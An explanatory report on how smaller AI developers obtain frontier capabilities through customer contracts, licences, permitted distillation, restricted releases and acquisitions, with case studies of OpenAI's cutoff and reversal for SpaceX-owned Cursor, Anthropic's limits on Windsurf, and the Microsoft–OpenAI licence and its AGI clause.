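# How smaller AI developers gain access to frontier capabilities through acquisition, partnership or privileged access

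## What a smaller developer lacks, and what access can give it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. In this report, the leaders are the few companies that build such models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a smaller developer is any developer whose own models are well behind theirs. "Smaller" refers to the strength of a company's models, not its size, so the term covers Apple and Microsoft as well as startups.

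A smaller developer that wants frontier capability can try to get it from a company that already has it. It can pay to use a leading company's model, license a copy, or get permission to train its own model on the outputs. Sometimes a leading company gives approved users a model that the public cannot get, and sometimes one company buys another. The developer gets something different from each route, and the differences are easiest to see by starting with what it lacks.

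### What it takes to build a frontier model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model. During training, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks well. To train a model this way, a developer needs computing power ("compute"), data, methods that work at this scale, and staff who know how to apply them.

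Compute is the easiest of these to price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run, the one that produces the finished model, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which compounds to roughly eightyfold in five years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. This growth is slightly slower than the older trend, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much.

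The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies showed a similar pattern when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, with about 23% going to final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with about 12% going to final runs. Most of the money goes on finding out what works, so a company that already knew could, in principle, avoid much of this spending.

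If followers save this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

The sums involved at the frontier have since grown far larger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. A year of MiniMax's research compute costs a thousandth of what Anthropic has raised. Lack of money alone keeps most developers from competing at this level.

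Apple and Microsoft could pay for a great many chips, so they are more likely to lack methods and people. The two are hard to separate, since much of what a leading developer knows about training is in the heads of staff who have tried things and seen them fail.

Without a deal, a smaller developer can still fall back on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On Epoch's capability index, that gap is about the size of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A deal with a leader therefore has to be worth more than a four-month gain, or give the smaller developer something that downloaded weights do not.

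### The levels of access

Most customers get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the owner's servers and receive answers, while the model itself stays on those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes API access from hosted access, where people can only use a particular app such as a chatbot. With an API, a developer can build the model into its own products and use it in its own research. It can also save the answers, which makes distillation technically possible, whether or not the contract allows it. Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher).

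The owner can end API access at any moment by refusing requests, and it can also change what the customer gets. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, passes flagged requests about life-sciences research to another model, Opus 5. Selected organisations get Mythos by invitation. Two customers with API access to the same weights may therefore be able to do different things with them.

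Fine-tuning also lets a customer change the model. The customer uploads its own examples, and the owner's servers train the model a little further on them, so that it handles, say, a company's legal documents in the way the company wants. Instructions in a request can do some of this, but they have to fit into every request and don't change the weights. The customer still doesn't hold the weights and loses the tuned version if the owner closes the service, but it keeps its examples and can use them to tune another model.

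Output probabilities give the customer more information than the text alone. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every piece that might come next. An ordinary API returns only the text, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls "black box" access. With "grey box" access, the API may also return *p(Y|x)*, the probability that the model gave to the output *Y* for the input *x*. This is useful for distillation, particularly if the API also returns the probabilities of alternative words. The student model can then learn that the teacher gave 90% to one word and 6% to another, instead of learning only which word the teacher chose.

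Owners have a reason to be careful here. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An owner can stop returning them, but it cannot recall the ones a customer has saved. (Charnock and colleagues rank fine-tuning above probabilities, because they have in mind safety testers with full access to the model's workings. A commercial fine-tuning service shows the customer much less.)

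A developer that holds the weights in its own data centre can run the model without sending anything to the owner or asking it for capacity. It can also examine the model's internal computations, copy the weights, and retrain the model however it likes, including to remove the safeguards. A contract may require the developer to delete the weights one day, and a court may enforce that, but the owner cannot cut off access itself. The owner's leverage comes from controlling the next version, because the developer's copy does not improve by itself. If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, anyone will soon be able to download a model about as good as a copy that was at the frontier when it arrived.

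Weights also give a developer little information about how to train their successor. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers of open-weight models typically publish the weights but keep back the training code and data. With access to research methods as well, a smaller developer can train its own next model. These methods include the recipes for preparing data, the settings that keep a large run stable, and the list of ideas that failed. On Denain and Wu's figures, 90% of OpenAI's compute spending went to things other than final runs, and a developer with these methods might avoid much of that spending. It would still have to pay for the final run and for producing some of the data it needs. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the best-known deal that covers research methods. An owner cannot take methods back once another company's engineers have learned them, so it can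 only forbid their use and then try to prove a breach.

The highest level of access is use of the leader's internal-only models, which the leader uses for its own work and has not released. They would probably be most valuable as research agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next. Learning the leader's methods gives a smaller developer what the leader has discovered so far, while a research agent could keep finding new things on the smaller developer's own problems. But the leader would almost certainly supply the agents through an API, and could withdraw them as easily as its cheapest public model. The smaller developer would keep whatever the agents had already made for it, including any model they had helped to train.

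Higher levels of access let a smaller developer do more, but they are not necessarily more secure. Weights and methods are hard for the owner to take back once shared, while every other kind of access lasts only as long as the owner consents to it.

### Why internal-only models matter

Writers on AI policy do not agree on what to call these models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the developing organisation, whether temporarily or permanently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues instead that a model is internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the company, even if the public can use it too, and prefers to call models that the public cannot use "unreleased models". The second definition may well be better for a regulator, but a smaller developer has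 the narrower question of whether the leading developer is working with something that smaller developers cannot buy.

Leading developers usually use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it. When models only answered questions, a delay like that put outsiders at little disadvantage. The disadvantage is greater once models do part of the work of AI research, because the leader then uses its best model to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes this point by calling internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment.

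To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose the leader's internal model makes its research 1.6 times as fast as unaided work, and the best public model makes a customer's research 1.4 times as fast. In a year the leader does 19.2 months' worth of unaided research and the customer does 16.8. Two companies that began level are now 2.4 months apart, and the gap grows every year that the better tool stays off the market. This example is too simple, because research also needs compute, and faster thinking does not produce more chips. But the multipliers are not far-fetched. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

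The clearest measured example of a gap also comes from Anthropic, whose August risk report described an internal-only system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general capability index, however, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the model, and that Anthropic did not give it a broad set of skills because it had a narrower purpose. If so, its lead was largest in the kind of work that helps to build the next model.

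These scores are only a rough guide. Mythos 5 scored lower on the researcher test than the older Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1. But the gap has not obviously closed. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether.

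Mathematical results give outsiders a rare look at unreleased models. In August, an unreleased research version of Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said at the time that the techniques were not expected to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Mills notes that by late November an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof, also produced with an unreleased version.

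Half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected leading developers to go on keeping their best research models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Leaders have a financial reason to release these models, since a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that building AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this has little reason to rent the tool to a competitor. One interviewee expected leaders to distil their largest models into cheaper ones and sell only those.

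Apart from acquisition, none of the usual routes reliably gives a smaller developer the top level of access. Restricted release comes closest. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave approved partners an unreleased model, but only for security work, not for training rival models.

| Route | Levels it usually reaches | What the smaller developer keeps if access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Customer contract | API requests, often fine-tuning, sometimes output probabilities | Saved answers and its own tuning examples |
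| Licence | Weights; research methods only if the contract includes them | The files and the knowledge in practice, but perhaps no right to use them |
| Permitted distillation | API requests with a right to train on the answers, sometimes output probabilities | The student model, if the contract allows |
| Restricted release | API requests to a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use | Work already done with it |
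| Acquisition | Everything the acquired company has: weights, methods, internal-only models | All of it, except staff who leave |

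## Buying access as a customer, and losing it

The simplest way to get access to a frontier model is to pay for it. A smaller company can open an account, accept the developer's standard terms and start sending requests within minutes. Large customers usually negotiate their own terms. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, a notice from August 2026, OpenAI explains that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms of service and use its models safely at scale.

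Cursor, a tool in which AI models write and edit software, had one of these contracts. Such contracts are normally private, but outsiders know more about this one because OpenAI tried to end it publicly.

### Price, capacity and data

Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Cursor priced its own model, Composer 2, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, according to undrcls' blog post *Cursor said “our model”. The developer said API*. At those rates, a request that sends 40,000 tokens of code and gets 2,000 back costs 2.5 cents, and an AI agent that makes 200 such requests per task costs $5 per task. An app maker that charges a flat $20 a month (an invented figure) loses money on any user who runs more than four such tasks that month.

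By August 2025, Cursor was running up huge bills with Anthropic for the models it bought, as Dotan reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (2025). Palazzolo, in *The Power of Defaults*, describes Cursor and similar customers as hurting because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady instead of cutting them. Both suppliers also sell coding tools that compete with Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic pays only the computing cost when it runs Claude in its own tool, while Cursor pays that cost plus Anthropic's margin. By March 2026, Garfinkle was warning in *Cursor's crossroads* (2026) that competition from the two companies could bring Cursor down.

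The supplier also decides how many requests it will handle. Ordinary accounts have rate limits, which cap the tokens a customer can use each minute, and a large customer can pay to reserve capacity. If the supplier reserves too little, users of a coding tool see slow answers or errors at busy times, which can do the customer a lot of harm even though the contract is still in force and the price has not changed.

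Data terms set what the supplier may keep. Requests from a coding tool often contain a company's private source code, so some businesses insist on "zero data retention", meaning the supplier stores nothing after it answers. A supplier can change these terms for a new model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

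### The ban on building competing models

The contract term that matters most to a smaller AI developer is the ban on using a leading company's model to build a rival one. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with exceptions for some in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models. Google's Gemini API terms barred customers from using the API to develop models that compete with it. Companies revise these terms often, and a custom contract can replace them.

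None of these wordings made clear what "compete" means. A model that only writes code competes with part of what a general-purpose model does, and it is unclear whether that counts. Anthropic's wording was broader because it covered products as well as models. Read literally, it would have applied to Cursor, which runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code. Anthropic evidently did not read it that way, since it kept selling to Cursor, but a customer in that position depends on the supplier's tolerance as much as on the wording.

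It is also unclear how much help counts as a breach. Copying a leading developer's answers into a training set clearly does. But suppose a startup's engineers ask Claude to fix a bug in the code that trains their own language model. The corrected code is an output, and it helps to develop a model that may compete. A strict reading of the terms would forbid this, along with much of the ordinary engineering at any company that both trains models and uses AI to write software.

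The supplier has trouble enforcing even a clear ban, because it cannot see what happens to answers after it sends them. Enforcement is harder when a customer resells the model inside a product. OpenAI may not know which Cursor user asked for what, because those users deal with Cursor. The research firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI could trace requests and enforce its terms more easily if each developer had an account with it directly. IDC also points out that a coding tool's outputs, which cover debugging, code review and long tasks with many steps, would be unusually useful to a company training a rival model.

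### Notice and change of control

A notice period sets how long the supplier must keep serving a customer after deciding to stop. A change-of-control clause lets one side end the contract when someone buys the other. Suppliers want such clauses because they choose customers partly by who owns them, and a direct rival may buy a startup that was previously a harmless customer.

OpenAI said its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited period after a change of control. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice with a proposed shutoff on 12 November, 76 days later, which it said was the maximum notice the contract allowed.

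A *maximum* is odd, since notice clauses usually set a minimum. The contract may have required any cancellation after a sale to take effect by a fixed date. The proposed shutoff was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the limit may well have been 90 days, although this is a guess based on the dates. OpenAI did say that it had set the cancellation for the latest date it could.

Even during the notice period, OpenAI supplied only the models Cursor already had and said it would withhold future ones, starting with Astra, its next flagship. Under the contract, Cursor was apparently entitled to continued service but not to new models. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a customer limited to an old model during a year's notice could end the year with a worse model than those anyone can download.

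The law gives a customer in this position little obvious help. Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that the European Union's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

### The Cursor cutoff

OpenAI had invested early in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had once tried to buy it, and had supplied it with models for nearly four years. But Anysphere's suppliers had become its competitors, and it wanted to train its own models, which takes a great deal of computing power.

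SpaceX had that computing power because in February 2026 it had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. In April, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX would give Cursor access to xAI's chips and would either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Nusca reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) that SpaceX chose in June to buy Cursor with stock, a few days after SpaceX's shares began trading. In July the two companies released Grok 4.5, a model they had built together, and Cursor offered it on every plan.

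Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice, writing that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service. It said this was because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms by training on outputs from OpenAI's models. Both companies were now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them.

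OpenAI's argument was about what Cursor's new owner might do, and it did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. The concern was reasonable, since the company that would collect OpenAI's outputs now also trained Grok. OpenAI also had a commercial motive that it did not mention in its notice. IDC judged that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative for developers who wanted OpenAI's models. Both motives favored withdrawal, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

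Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said the companies were in talks, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, he also said Cursor had for years treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5%.

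Truell had an incentive to make the loss look small, and traffic is an imperfect measure of it. Developers may send routine work to cheap models and save an expensive one for the hardest problems, so a 5% share of traffic can understate a model's importance. Cursor also appealed to people partly because it let them choose among models, including ones they seldom used. Still, if the figure is roughly right, Cursor could have survived the cutoff.

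Anthropic could have done far more damage, but its co-founder Tom Brown said hours after OpenAI's announcement that the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX, and IDC thinks access to SpaceX's computing power is a plausible reason for Anthropic's support for Cursor.

Cursor's users could have partly worked around the cutoff by opening their own OpenAI accounts, paying standard prices, and entering their access keys in Cursor's settings. According to Tom's Guide, this would not have restored autocomplete, automatic model choice, cloud agents or the command-line version, among other features. Users could also have installed Codex as an extension inside Cursor. Cursor would then still have been the editor, but OpenAI would have supplied the AI product and dealt with the customer.

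OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 12 November OpenAI temporarily extended access to its existing models while negotiations continued. OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build", and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the deal will also extend Astra to more developers and businesses.

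The companies have not disclosed the financial terms. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI says that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams made it possible. This suggests some technical control on outputs as well as new contract language, but OpenAI has not described the control.

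SpaceX had the same owner in December as in August, and xAI had the same track record, so better safeguards, better terms or both were evidently enough to meet OpenAI's objection. The change-of-control clause worked as a right to renegotiate. It gave OpenAI a short period in which it could credibly threaten to leave, and OpenAI ended up with more protection than its old contract had provided. Apart from Astra, what OpenAI gave SpaceX in return is not public.

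### Windsurf, a year earlier

Anthropic had already limited a coding tool's access over a change of owner. In the spring of 2025, press reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, for about $3 billion. Windsurf did not get direct access to the Claude 4 models when they came out in May, although its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. In June, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude.

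Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

OpenAI had not bought Windsurf when Anthropic cut the startup's access, and the deal collapsed in July. A change-of-control clause normally takes effect only when a sale goes through, so Anthropic presumably relied on its discretion over capacity. That made the cut much faster than OpenAI's later one. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after Cognition bought the company. Cognition was another startup that made AI coding tools, but it was not one of the leaders.

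A year later Anthropic did not cut off Cursor's access, although Cursor's new owner also trained competing models. The State of AI remarks that Anthropic had been the first to cut off a customer in this way. A supplier's past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a buyer will lose access.

### What the buyer keeps

A company that acquires a business like Cursor gets its software, staff, users and any models it has trained. It also takes over the supply contracts, but each supplier may be able to cancel, offer less capacity or hold back its next model. Suppliers are most likely to cut off a buyer that competes with them. Windsurf, for example, lost access to a supplier's models when OpenAI was expected to buy it, and regained access when Cognition became the buyer instead.

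SpaceX kept nearly all its access. Existing OpenAI models stayed available throughout, and it went without Astra for a few months at most. But its circumstances were favourable, because it already had Grok in the product, OpenAI carried a small share of the traffic, and Anthropic stayed. If Anthropic had left as well, SpaceX would have owned a $60 billion coding tool without the model family that much of the product depended on. The acquisition did not protect it against that. A cautious buyer would ask for the suppliers' written consent before closing, or value the company as if their models might disappear.

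The seller is at risk before a sale closes. Windsurf lost much of its supply of model access while it was still independent, because OpenAI was interested in buying it, and the sale later failed.

### How customers protect themselves

Many customers buy from several suppliers. Cursor did, which is why it could contemplate losing OpenAI as a supplier. Using several suppliers requires extra engineering work. A coding tool surrounds the model with software, often called a harness, that chooses which files the model receives, lets it run programs and checks the results. Models respond differently to the same harness, so a company that supports five models has to test and adjust for each. IDC argues that developing one model and one harness together can produce better performance than is easy to reach when the two come from different developers. Splitting purchases may also make it harder for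 the customer to get a volume discount.

Having several suppliers also protects a customer less if they all have the same reason to withdraw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell coding tools, so any of them might object to a rival owning Cursor. Each withdrawal makes the customer more dependent on the remaining suppliers. IDC expected OpenAI's withdrawal to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic.

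A customer can train its own model instead. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* cites employees who said that Truell called an emergency all-hands meeting on 5 January 2026 and told staff that Cursor needed to do this. Cursor released Composer 2 as its own model, but less than 15 hours later a developer found a name in the service's responses that pointed to Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute that went into the model, which leaves about three quarters for Cursor's own training.

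Training its own model is probably a customer's strongest protection, since no supplier can switch off a model that runs on the customer's own servers. It is also the most expensive, and the costs led Cursor to depend on SpaceX for computing power. That partnership ended in the sale that let OpenAI cancel. A customer that trains its own model also comes closer to breaking the ban on building competing models, and has to be able to show where its training data came from.

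Better contract terms cost less to maintain but are harder to get. A customer can ask for longer notice, guaranteed capacity, access to new models on the day of their release, or a change-of-control clause that forbids only a few named buyers. The supplier will want something in return, most likely a minimum annual spend, which the customer owes even if a better model appears elsewhere. A startup that hopes to sell itself to a leader's rival would benefit most from a narrower change-of-control clause, but the leader has the least reason to grant it one.

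## Licences that hand over models and methods

OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor in 76 days because Cursor only sent requests to models that OpenAI controlled. A licence can instead hand over the weights and research methods. Few leading developers have agreed to anything like this. Apple has an agreement with Google, but the best-documented case is Microsoft's licence from OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the two companies have revised it at least three times since the start of 2025.

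### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI needed the money for computing power and did not want to build a product to earn it, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft could therefore sell technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, but not AGI itself. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, though other companies could still use it through the API.

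If a contract's terms change when AGI arrives, the parties need a way to tell when that has happened, and the charter's definition is too vague. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024 and Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test makes more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would keep its licence until OpenAI could pay it back, than as a measure of intelligence. A narrow system might pass it by being lucrative, and thin margins might keep a brilliant one from passing.

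According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly still worried that it might declare this early to get out of the deal or change its terms. The two accounts are consistent if it was up to OpenAI to declare AGI but the profit test limited when it could do so.

### The October 2025 agreement

In 2025 OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and wanted Microsoft's support. Under a new agreement announced on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft backed the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The agreement also split Microsoft's licence into separate rights with different end dates.

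Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI did not define, but exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft can run the models on its own machines, sell them through Azure, and build them into products such as its Copilot assistant. It also gets OpenAI's new models as they come out, so its access won't become outdated as a single copy would, provided OpenAI stays at the frontier and keeps releasing what it builds.

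Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were to end sooner, when an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defined this research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". These rights let Microsoft's engineers apply what OpenAI has learned to their own models without repeating many of the experiments behind it.

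To use a method they have licensed, a company's engineers also need documentation, and often long conversations with the people who developed it. In 2024, the press reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained that OpenAI was too slow to hand over new technology. The 2025 agreement still required OpenAI to share many of its techniques and breakthroughs, Fortune reported, but neither company has described how this works.

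The agreement excluded weights, model architecture (the design of the network), fine-tuning code and inference code (the software that runs a trained model) from the research category. This exclusion helped Microsoft, because its research rights would end before its rights to these items. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's methods at once, but would presumably have kept its rights to the weights and inference code through 2032.

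By contrast, OpenAI listed "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research, which gave Microsoft a claim to those models, the highest level of access. That claim would end with Microsoft's other research rights. OpenAI could then keep its best model for its own work and owe Microsoft no access to it, even though Microsoft's licence to released models still had years to run. A verified AGI that OpenAI used only for its own research would probably be the most valuable model it had ever built, and Microsoft would lose its claim to that model on the day the panel confirmed it was AGI.

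The word "intended" also gives OpenAI discretion, since it could treat a model as internal for a year and then sell it. The public summary leaves unclear how the agreement classifies the weights of an internal-only model, because weights in general fall outside the research category and internal-only models fall inside it. The contract itself may specify this.

Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, most likely a cap on the computing power used to train them. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but published no numbers.

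A ceiling that is generous at first can soon become restrictive. If it were ten times the largest training run of October 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year (both numbers are invented), leading developers would reach it after about 20 months, in mid-2027. From then on, Microsoft could not use OpenAI's methods to train a model as large as theirs. It could still train one without OpenAI's technology, but it might have to prove that it had done so, which would be hard if its engineers had spent years learning OpenAI's methods.

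### What changed in April 2026

The next revision followed a February 2026 deal in which Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that Microsoft's exclusive licence and the process for determining AGI had not changed. They added that "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, in which the server keeps nothing between requests, would run on Azure even if they came from a product made with Amazon. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

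Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (a news report) gives the rate of these payments as 20%.

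When Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, its engineers could still use everything they had before. But its cloud business lost an advantage over Amazon and Google, which could now sell the same models, and Microsoft's shares fell about 3% that day, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

AGI affected at least five terms of the October agreement, and OpenAI's announcement of the amendment covers only three of them. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison thought so "as far as I can tell", and The Next Web reported that the amendment had removed the clause entirely.

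| Term | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 agreement | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Exclusivity ends | Already non-exclusive |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Exclusivity ends | OpenAI can use any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Payments stop accruing | Continues through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods and internal-only models | Rights end, if 2030 has not come first | Not public |
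| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's models | Thresholds no longer apply | Not public |

An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so the research rights and the thresholds probably survive. But OpenAI said the aim was to simplify the partnership, and an expert panel on AGI would be an obvious thing to drop. If the panel was dropped, the research rights might now last until a fixed date or might be gone.

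Microsoft's filings do not make clear whether its licence from OpenAI covers research methods. In its annual report for the year to June, *Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft writes that it holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". This does not mention research methods, but the word "including" does not rule them out. The material contracts that Microsoft lists as exhibits are mostly pay plans and indemnification agreements, and none is with OpenAI. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus might reveal more.

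If the research terms survive, OpenAI still has a reason to declare AGI early, because it could then stop sharing its methods. Declaring AGI would no longer reduce its revenue-share payments.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft trained its small Phi language models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The Phi-4 Technical Report, from December 2024, describes the earlier Phi models as largely distilling the capabilities of GPT-4. An ordinary customer that did this might have broken OpenAI's ban on building competing models. Microsoft presumably had permission, but it is not clear whether that came from the licence or another agreement.

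MAI-1-preview was a more direct attempt to build a general-purpose model. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and released it for testing in August 2025. It entered a popular public ranking in 13th place, behind models from several smaller companies. That November, days after the new agreement with OpenAI, Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence.

Microsoft described MAI-1-preview as trained end to end in-house. This means its own staff ran the training, but they could have used methods learned from OpenAI under the licence. There is no good public evidence either way. In its 10-K, Microsoft attributes part of the year's 7% rise in operating expenses to computing power for research, AI talent and data, but the figures do not show how much of its work builds on OpenAI's.

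### Amazon's narrower rights

Amazon has invested heavily in both Anthropic and OpenAI but appears to have obtained much less of their technology. When Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023, the special rights went to customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), who would get early access to tools for customising Anthropic's models. A year later, when it invested another $4 billion, Amazon said that AWS customers would for a time be the only ones able to fine-tune each new Claude model on their own data. These rights help Amazon attract cloud customers but do not help it build its own Nova models.

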